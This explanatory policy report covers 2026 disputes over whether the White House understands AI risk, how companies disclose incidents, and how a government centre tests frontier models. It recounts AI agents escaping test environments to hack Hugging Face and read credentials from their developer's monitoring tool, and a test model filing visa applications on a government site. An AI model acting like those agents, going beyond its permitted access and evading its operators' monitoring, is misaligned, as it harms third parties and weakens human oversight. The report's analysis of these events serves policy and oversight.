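# Claims that the White House is poorly informed about AI risk, and how the US government gets technical advice

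## What is claimed, and who advises the president on AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The United States government learns what these models can do either from the companies or by testing the models itself. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of test environments and attacked other firms. By September, people in the industry and some inside the administration doubted that President Donald Trump was well informed about the risks. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks, an investor who advises the president on technology, countered that the warnings themselves were bad information.

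The dispute is about three kinds of harm, of which cyberattack is the most immediate. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both hospitals repairing their systems and intruders trying to break in. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says attackers could freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals and take telecommunications offline. Washington got a concrete example of the danger in Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in the spring of 2026. By mid-April, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had arranged to meet Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about the model, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

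The fear about biological weapons is that a model could supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. *‘It’s going to be fine’*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Anthropic announced in September that unidentified people had tried to get around its controls for this purpose. Such attempts show that people want the help, but not how much help a model gives.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot reliably stop it. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning models with human interests, puts the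 chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Investigators can reconstruct the July attack, but extinction is a forecast that a person who has read all the evidence may still reject.

### Who says that the White House is badly informed

Several people have made the claim, mostly in September 2026, but they differ a good deal in what they assert.

The best-known claim came from a person whom the Los Angeles Times identified only as a senior industry source. In the second week of September, the source told the paper that "it's not clear the president understands the technology" and that Trump "may just be figuring out what all of this means." The remark concerns only Trump, and the source hedged it twice. The source called most of the administration "accelerationist" (in favour of faster development), but made exceptions for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of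 the National Cyber Director, whom the source saw as the most worried about an unchecked "intelligence explosion" (a runaway in which AI builds ever better AI). The source also said that the leading companies were putting less effort into persuading Trump than into working with lawmakers on regulation. That gives someone in the industry some reason to describe the president as a lost cause, though the description may still be accurate.

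A few days later the Wall Street Journal published an article that also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. According to people familiar with the matter, some White House aides had to learn about AI as they went along and asked people in the industry how certain things work. This is a mild criticism, since officials become informed by asking, although these aides were asking the firms they might have to regulate. The article also contains a harsher claim, that Trump's aides have had little luck convincing him that AI has significant downsides. That criticism applies to Trump rather than his aides, who evidently know of the downsides and have told him.

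CNN reported that White House officials privately admitted they were worried by Trump's apparent disregard for the dangers of AI, according to *„Страхът от ИИ е измама!“* on the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. His advisers also said that he mostly uses AI to make images for his social media accounts. Trump told a technology conference on 14 September that he had a genetic gift for the subject because his uncle taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

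Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University (not to be confused with David Sacks), comes closest of the named critics to saying outright that nobody had briefed the president. On 13 September, reporters at a golf course in Ireland asked Trump about the industry's warnings, and he answered that America was ahead of China. In a Common Dreams op-ed the next day, *The Blind Leading the Sighted*, Sachs observed that the answer drew on no agency assessment, briefing, adviser or scientific body, and concluded that "There was nothing to cite." His observation is fair, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Trump may have been briefed without mentioning it, and the Journal's reporters describe almost daily meetings of senior officials on AI risk, with the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency taking part in some evaluations. Sachs later told Common Dreams, in *'Madness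 and Puerility'*, that the country was "in the grip of madness and puerility", which is a judgment of Trump's temperament and has little to do with his sources.

Several other people whom readers might count as witnesses are making a different complaint:

- Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, attacked the channel of advice. In late 2025 he accused Sacks of a conflict of interest and said that a rising technocratic oligarchy was leading the White House to ruin, in remarks to the New York Times that the Taiwanese outlet UDN relayed in *白宮AI「沙皇」利益衝突太明顯？*. By September 2026 he was simply at odds with the president over policy: "This is one we're going to have to disagree on," he told NPR, in an interview carried as WYSO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026).
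- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, called the administration's approach "unfocused, ad hoc", as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. That is criticism of a policy.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, objects that the administration is classifying its testing procedures and moving oversight into the intelligence agencies. His fear, in 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to* (2026), is of government control over access to the models.
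- Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government". He doubts only that the change of mind is happening fast enough.
- Landymore (2026), in *Trump Living in Alternate World of AI Slop, Insiders Say*, passed on accounts of a president isolated among fawning coverage. They concern his information in general, with no special bearing on AI risk.

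The evidence that the president misunderstands the risks comes largely from anonymous sources. Anonymity protects aides who would otherwise lose their jobs for speaking, but it also hides their motives, which matter here because the officials who want more oversight have been losing an internal fight. An aide on the losing side may sincerely attribute the president's position to ignorance when a colleague on the winning side would consider it a reasonable judgement.

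### The opposite claim

Trump has publicly argued the reverse. When reporters asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any," and said his concern was losing to China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. Four days later he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centers, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). He likened the alarm to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

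Along with the insults, Trump made an argument, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if the government enforced it strongly. He also maintained that his administration already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". In a phone call to the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles, he repeated that the whole thing was a hoax and then said "we have to be a little bit careful". CBN reported this concession in *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, but most of the coverage left it out.

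Vance put the suspicion more mildly. He told reporters that week that it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". A reasonable version of his worry is that large firms can afford to comply with rules that would put a small rival out of business, so they may welcome them. Bannon shares this worry even though he wants regulation. He warned NPR's listeners that new rules could give the largest laboratories a competitive "moat".

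Sacks has gone furthest. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), a piece on a conservative opinion site, reports that he has portrayed AI alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. The reference to open-source AI makes this a charge of commercial self-interest. Anyone can download and run an open model, often at little cost, so a scare that led to restrictions on such models would protect the companies that sell access to closed ones. In June, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks made an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. He said that America might lose its lead, which he put at six to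 nine months, if an agency had to approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Both camps judge the executives' warnings by their motives. Sachs finds the executives credible because they asked for restraint against their own interests, while Vance suspects they may gain from it in some way they have not disclosed. Neither argument can establish whether a model is dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. These delays make a manufactured scare seem less likely, because companies that wanted to frighten the public would have had good reason to publish sooner.

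### Five faults, and plain disagreement

"Badly informed" covers several different troubles, and each has its own remedy. Take a driver and the brakes of a car.

- Information is absent when nobody has inspected the brakes.
- It is late when the manufacturer's recall letter arrives after the crash.
- It is slanted when the mechanic who recommends new brakes earns a commission on every set.
- It is mistaken when an honest mechanic misreads the gauge and reports the wrong thickness.
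- It is disregarded when the driver has a correct report and leaves it unopened in the glove box.

All five appear in the arguments of 2026. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and kept it secret, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Reed Albergotti of Semafor suspected that there was little to hide, writing that the government was not hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If he was right, this was a case of absence. The breakouts that companies disclosed months afterwards are examples of lateness. Bannon accuses Sacks of slant, and Sacks accuses the safety movement of slant in the opposite direction. Trump's critics consider his assurance that "we'll always have something to stop them" a mistake. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off the September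 alarm, argues that a system able to copy itself to other computers would survive being unplugged. The aides who say that they cannot get the president to take the downsides seriously are describing disregard.

A president can also understand the risks of AI and decide to accept them. Others may think that decision reckless, but better advice would not change it. Some of the evidence about Trump fits this description. *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, in The Straits Times, reports that when two OpenAI executives showed him a video generator in June 2024, he himself asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him. Marcus (2026), in *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI*, relayed a New York Times report that the president plays down AI fears for economic reasons. A CNN analysis, which the Greek site enikos.gr summarised in *Ντόναλντ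 Τραμπ*, adds the stock market, competition with China and a long-standing dislike of regulation. A president can have these priorities while fully understanding the risks.

Trump could hold these views and also be wrong about the facts, so the two explanations are hard to separate from outside. He believes that a rogue system can be switched off. If he would accept tighter rules once he stopped believing this, it matters whether anyone has given him the evidence. The quality of his briefings makes little difference if he would refuse those rules anyway for the sake of the race with China. His public remarks contain both kinds of reason, often together.

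### The offices, and the route to the president

Several bodies exist to supply the president with technical knowledge or to act on it.

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the president's science staff. Michael Kratsios directs it, and it coordinates science and technology policy across the government.
- The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists of outside members, who keep their jobs in business or research. Sacks has co-chaired it since March 2026, when he gave up his post as the administration's AI and crypto "czar".
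- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, advises the president on cybersecurity.
- The National Security Council brings the president together with the cabinet members responsible for defence and foreign affairs. Its staff collects the views of departments and intelligence agencies before he decides.
- The Commerce Department's testing centre assesses frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and since autumn 2026 has carried the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration's preferred term for AI. In November its staff were already reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

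In October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By early December officials had met the companies again. The companies committed to hiring outside auditors by the end of the year and convening an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

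A looser circle of people around these offices also has access to the president. In a January interview, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, counted four coalitions competing for his attention on AI, one in favour of speed and three united against it (Perrotta 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). By September the Journal was reporting that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross often pressed for more scrutiny, while Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged a light touch.

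When the process is orderly, the developer of a frontier model learns about it first, by training it and trying it out. Government testers receive part of what the developer knows and add their own results; the White House asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Advisers then summarize the findings for the president, who decides. But the heads of the companies also phone Trump directly, bypassing the testers who might have checked their claims and the advisers who might have noticed what they left out. Administration officials have told executives that these calls make it hard to build a consensus, according to the Hindustan Times text.

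## What AI companies tell the government

For weeks or months before its release, a frontier model exists only inside the company that built it. Staff there train it, test it for dangerous abilities and use it in their own work, so they are the first to see what goes wrong. Officials can try the model after its release, but by then it has safeguards, and they still need the company's records to learn what happened during development.

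The government had a closer view of some earlier technologies. A federal laboratory, Los Alamos, led work on nuclear technology, and the internet grew out of research at a Defense Department agency. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers contrast that history with AI, where private firms own almost 94 percent of the computing capacity in the United States. They found that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise but lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. For example, a developer may know that its model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw but not know that a military network has many of them.

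The government does not depend entirely on AI companies to learn of attacks, because victims and independent researchers sometimes notice them first. But when Hugging Face detected intruders on its servers in July 2026, it could not tell whose agents they were and had to learn that from OpenAI.

### Cards, tests, briefings and incident reports

A system card is a public report in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Companies usually publish it when they release the model, so officials who rely on it learn of a danger no sooner than criminals do. The developer also decides which results to include. As Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, a company that runs its own evaluations and publishes its own safety assessments can end up as both the creator and the main assessor of the technology. No federal law requires companies to publish system cards.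 Some states have begun to require transparency plans, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary of recent policy by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

A testing agreement gives government staff access to the model itself before release. In the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department's centre announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the newsletter Superintelligence reported. Testers no longer have to rely on the developer's reported results, but they see only the version of the model that the developer provides. These agreements are voluntary and vary in scope. Microsoft signed a deliberately broader one with Britain's AI Security Institute on the same day as its American one.

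Private briefings are faster and leave less of a record. An executive phones an official or visits the White House, and the company chooses when to do it, whom to brief and what to say. Briefings can include details too sensitive for a system card. They are also voluntary at the federal level, and the official who hears one may not pass it on to the agency that needs it.

Several states require AI companies to report critical incidents, as Crowell & Moring's lawyers note, but a report to a state does not automatically reach the White House. In October the Super Intelligence Force told Axios that reporting and fixing incidents was a national security duty and no longer voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relayed the statement and noted that Axios had described no way of monitoring compliance and no penalty for failing to report.

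### From a duty to report to an offer of access

The largest AI developers once had to report to the federal government. President Joe Biden introduced the requirement on 30 October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which among other things lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first. A company training a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected them from intruders, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

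"Large enough" referred to the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A company can work out before training starts whether it will cross such a threshold, which makes the duty hard to overlook. But computation is only a rough guide to ability, and a later model may do the same things with much less of it.

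The duty took effect in January 2024. Axios reported in *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) that this was the first formal programme for sharing safety information between the most powerful developers and the federal government. Companies had to report before releasing a model but did not need the department's permission to release it. Industry groups still objected that a government review would slow innovation. A Commerce spokesperson declined to name the companies subject to the rule, so outsiders could not check who was complying. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

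More than sixteen months passed before Trump issued terms of his own. His order of 2 June 2026, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things:

- a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, on the strength of which the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model";
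- a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access.

Coverage under the order now depends on a model's abilities, which are closer to what officials worry about than the size of its training run. However, hacking is the only ability that counts. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resists the people running it, is not covered unless it is also dangerously good at hacking, whereas Biden's threshold covered every large model regardless of its abilities. Because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

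Under the order's main term, developers may give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". A company that allowed a single day would still comply, and the release to partners may come well before the public gets the model. Press accounts often describe the term as a submission 30 days before release, as Semafor did. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) said the government would get access up to 30 days before companies release their models "more broadly". The government could therefore see a model earlier than these accounts imply, but for a much shorter time.

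Semafor may still be right about current practice, because it was describing the framework that the White House completed in August, which could include a firm 30-day period. The White House will not publish the framework, and on 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. Reed Albergotti of Semafor pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy does little for public confidence in the testers. But he also thought that the framework's real use was to give the government a head start, and that the government had reason to keep what it learns about offensive hacking to itself. The White House could reconcile these arguments by publishing which models it wants to see, and when, while keeping the tests and their results classified. It is unclear which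 models the framework covers. Reuters reported in *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) that only a few models would undergo the tests, and Semafor cited a Politico report that cheaper AI software would be exempt.

Taking part is voluntary. There is no penalty for refusing, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that a developer could apparently also release a model over the government's objections, and that nobody knows what would happen if the 30 days (90 in an earlier draft) ran out before the testers had finished.

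Refusing to share information may still be risky. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. In February, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Neither measure punished a refusal to share information, but any company weighing a refusal that summer knew about both. The June directive also gives developers a reason to say less, since a company that shows the government a weakness in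 its own model may give it grounds for an export ban.

### What the September accord adds

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company agrees to run internal controls that monitor its models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical dangers and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

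None of the accord's four layers includes a report to the government or the public, so the accord doesn't commit the companies to disclose anything to Washington. If an auditor found that a model had been getting into other people's computers, the finding would go only to the board committee. The accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal requirement or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

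The accord could still improve what the government learns later. Auditors produce written findings, which Congress or a court can demand more easily than an engineer's memories. How useful the findings are will depend on standards that the companies have yet to write. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to write them, but meeting carries legal risk because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

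### Two incidents, day by day

The attack on Hugging Face shows how long news of an incident can take to reach officials. Simon Willison, a software developer, described the middle of the timeline on his blog (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article that drew on the Wall Street Journal, gives the date of the attack. OpenAI (2026) dated its announcement 21 July.

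| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have attacked it, without knowing whose. OpenAI gets in touch about the breach, unaware of its own part in it | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI connects several signs of trouble on its internal systems and starts revoking credentials | 8 |
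| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials, and realises that its own agents were the attackers | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 23 July | A White House official says that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has received a briefing | 12 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 |

Most of the delay in July came before OpenAI knew what had happened. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack while OpenAI was still making enquiries, unaware that it was responsible. Once OpenAI made the connection, it went public within about a day. A law requiring companies to report within, say, 72 hours of discovery would have changed little in this case.

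A law that covered near misses might have changed more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the first signs well before 11 July. If OpenAI had been required to report them, the government could have heard about the problem in June. Outside investigators have not settled how OpenAI should have interpreted the signs, partly because their remit was narrow. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91 pages cover the week of the attack thoroughly.

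It is less clear when Kratsios, the science adviser, was briefed. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, a Reuters story of 23 July, quotes a White House official but gives no date for the briefing. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so Kratsios must have learned of the attack between 20 and 23 July. He may have heard a day before the public or after it was in the news.

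What he heard is not public either. The scale of the attack became public only with the technical report, 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement. Axios reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They had also breached OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. An official would want to know about those credentials early, because their exposure affects how far OpenAI could trust its own monitoring. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, IAPS, an AI policy research institute, observes that what policymakers learn of the event "depends on voluntary disclosure". It proposes that Congress ask whether OpenAI has internal rules on when to report such incidents to law enforcement or the government, and whether staff followed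 them.

In the other case, the delay after discovery was longer. An incident at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred on 18 June 2026. It was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred. Depending on the date in August, discovery took 44 to 74 days, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the government was notified. A short deadline running from discovery would have made a big difference here, though it would have made none in the Hugging Face case.

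American agencies have had to rely on developers in the same way. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filled in visa applications on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems, according to UA.News. The episode became public in October, more than four months after the May application. Anthropic also published a report confirming several incidents, but it did not name the systems involved, so the State Department could not have learned from the report that it was one of the targets.

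### Why companies hold back

OpenAI's stated reason in July was that it had not finished investigating. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson promising a technical report "once the review is complete", without giving a date. At a press round table the day before, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions for the same reason. This caution has merits because first accounts of a breach are often wrong and can misdirect defenders. But an official deciding whether to warn hospitals or banks does not need the finished account. A reporting rule could require an immediate short notice of what happened and whom to call, and allow weeks for the full report.

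Companies can also cite security as a reason to withhold information. Technical details of an attack help others repeat it, and a candid account of what a model can break into would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to keep the information from the government, because the agencies involved handle classified material every day. Those agencies can still leak, and each new holder of a secret is another target. The June order partly addresses this concern by making government access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk.

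A company has the most reason to protect its trade secrets before it releases a model, when test results and access to the model could reveal methods that rivals would pay for. The June order therefore provides for intellectual-property protection and nondisclosure terms. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information about incidents, because the date of a break-in, its target and the damage done will rarely reveal how a company trains its models.

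Liability is harder to answer, because a company that reports a break-in by its own agents may be giving evidence against itself. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, gave the administration's view on 17 October: "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The June order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions AI agents. The courts would have to decide whether that could apply to a test that accidentally led to a break-in, and few companies will want to be the first to have such a case decided. Private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees are all becoming more aggressive, according to Crowell & Moring.

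One possible answer is for regulators to agree not to use a company's prompt report as evidence against it. The company would still be liable for the conduct it reported, and victims could sue using other evidence. This would reward candour, but if the protection were too broad, a careless company could escape the consequences by confessing quickly.

Egan and colleagues expected the voluntary approach to weaken as companies had more to lose by disclosing. They recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers, who can reveal what their employers withhold. They also wanted OSTP and the Commerce Department's testing centre to prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary methods failed. Events in 2026 tested their prediction, with mixed results. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack promptly once it understood it, but other breakouts stayed private for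 weeks or months. The industry's usual objection to compulsory measures is that review slows innovation. This applies mainly to checks before release, since a report filed after an incident takes staff time but does not delay a product.

### Reporting standards under discussion

The Super Intelligence Force has until about 1 February 2027 to deliver its recommendations, and Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority. In October he said he wanted a timely and comprehensive process for companies and agencies to identify harms and coordinate their response. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider a mandatory rule.

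When members of the task force met on 12 November, according to CNA, its vice chair Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on a national standard for incident reports from AI developers, which would also cover sharing cybersecurity information. The group also considered how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The two kinds of report complement each other. A full account of the July attack required both Hugging Face, which could say when it happened and what it hit, and OpenAI, which could say where it came from.

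The meeting produced no binding rule. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting requirements, although the task force had described reporting as a duty a month earlier. A workable standard would have to specify which events count, how soon after discovery a company must report them, and which office receives the report. Evidence from the summer suggests that the definition of an event matters at least as much as the deadline, because a standard limited to confirmed break-ins would have missed the early warning signs at OpenAI no matter how quickly companies had to report.

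The task force is asking for more openness at a time when the legal protection for it is in doubt. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies when they monitor their networks for threats, which might otherwise violate wiretapping and surveillance rules, and when they voluntarily share what they find. In September 2026 Congress passed a stopgap that extended the law until early December. A lapse would not forbid sharing, but it would give company lawyers a reason to advise against it. Even in force, the law gives AI developers only partial protection, because it covers monitoring and sharing but not liability for damage done by a company's own agents.

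## How the government tests AI models itself

An official who doubts what a company says about its model can ask government scientists to test the model. A small Commerce Department office, which has had three names in three years, does most of the publicly known government testing. Intelligence agencies run other tests in secret, and in June 2026 the White House began shifting testing towards them.

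### An office inside the standards institute

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The centre cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements that year. In December 2024, the centre and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which UK AISI describes as a pre-deployment test.

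In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department described the center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes the complaint behind the change, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

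Testing continued under the new name. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

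Companies also benefit from working with the government. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that the government's expertise helps it anticipate risks to national security and public safety.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate under its present name. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of what AI systems can do, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It looks for back doors in foreign systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That role can conflict with testing, since an alarming test result is often an argument for regulation.

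The mandate's examples don't include loss of control, the danger that surfaced in July, but the centre has begun to work on it. By mid-November NIST was announcing guidance from the centre on how to prepare for and respond to incidents while training and evaluating AI systems.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. EA Crux Project gives the same figure for the centre's first budget in March 2024, so funding appears not to have grown while the models became far more capable. The centre also has other duties to pay for. NIST lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy, and a research partnership with the non-profit OpenMined. AP calls the division tiny and reports that staff have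 been leaving.

### How the centre tested a Chinese model

The centre's best-known public evaluations are of Chinese models, which it can often download without needing permission. In autumn 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also warned of censorship in the models' answers.

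CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) details the method used in a more recent evaluation. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight (freely downloadable) model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its tests on 8 July and released the results on 17 July.

The testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. They did not use Z.ai's online service, so the company could not see the questions. To check their setup, they repeated two public tests on which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results.

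They compared GLM-5.2 mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the tests of ability, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests. The scores therefore reflect abilities that an ordinary customer can't fully access.

The hardest hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The model then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers track its progress, from crashing the program to running an attacker's own code, and its score is the share of available markers it reaches.

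Another test, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, the model rewrites a software tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The remaining tests cover bug fixing, science and mathematics.

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
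| Attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

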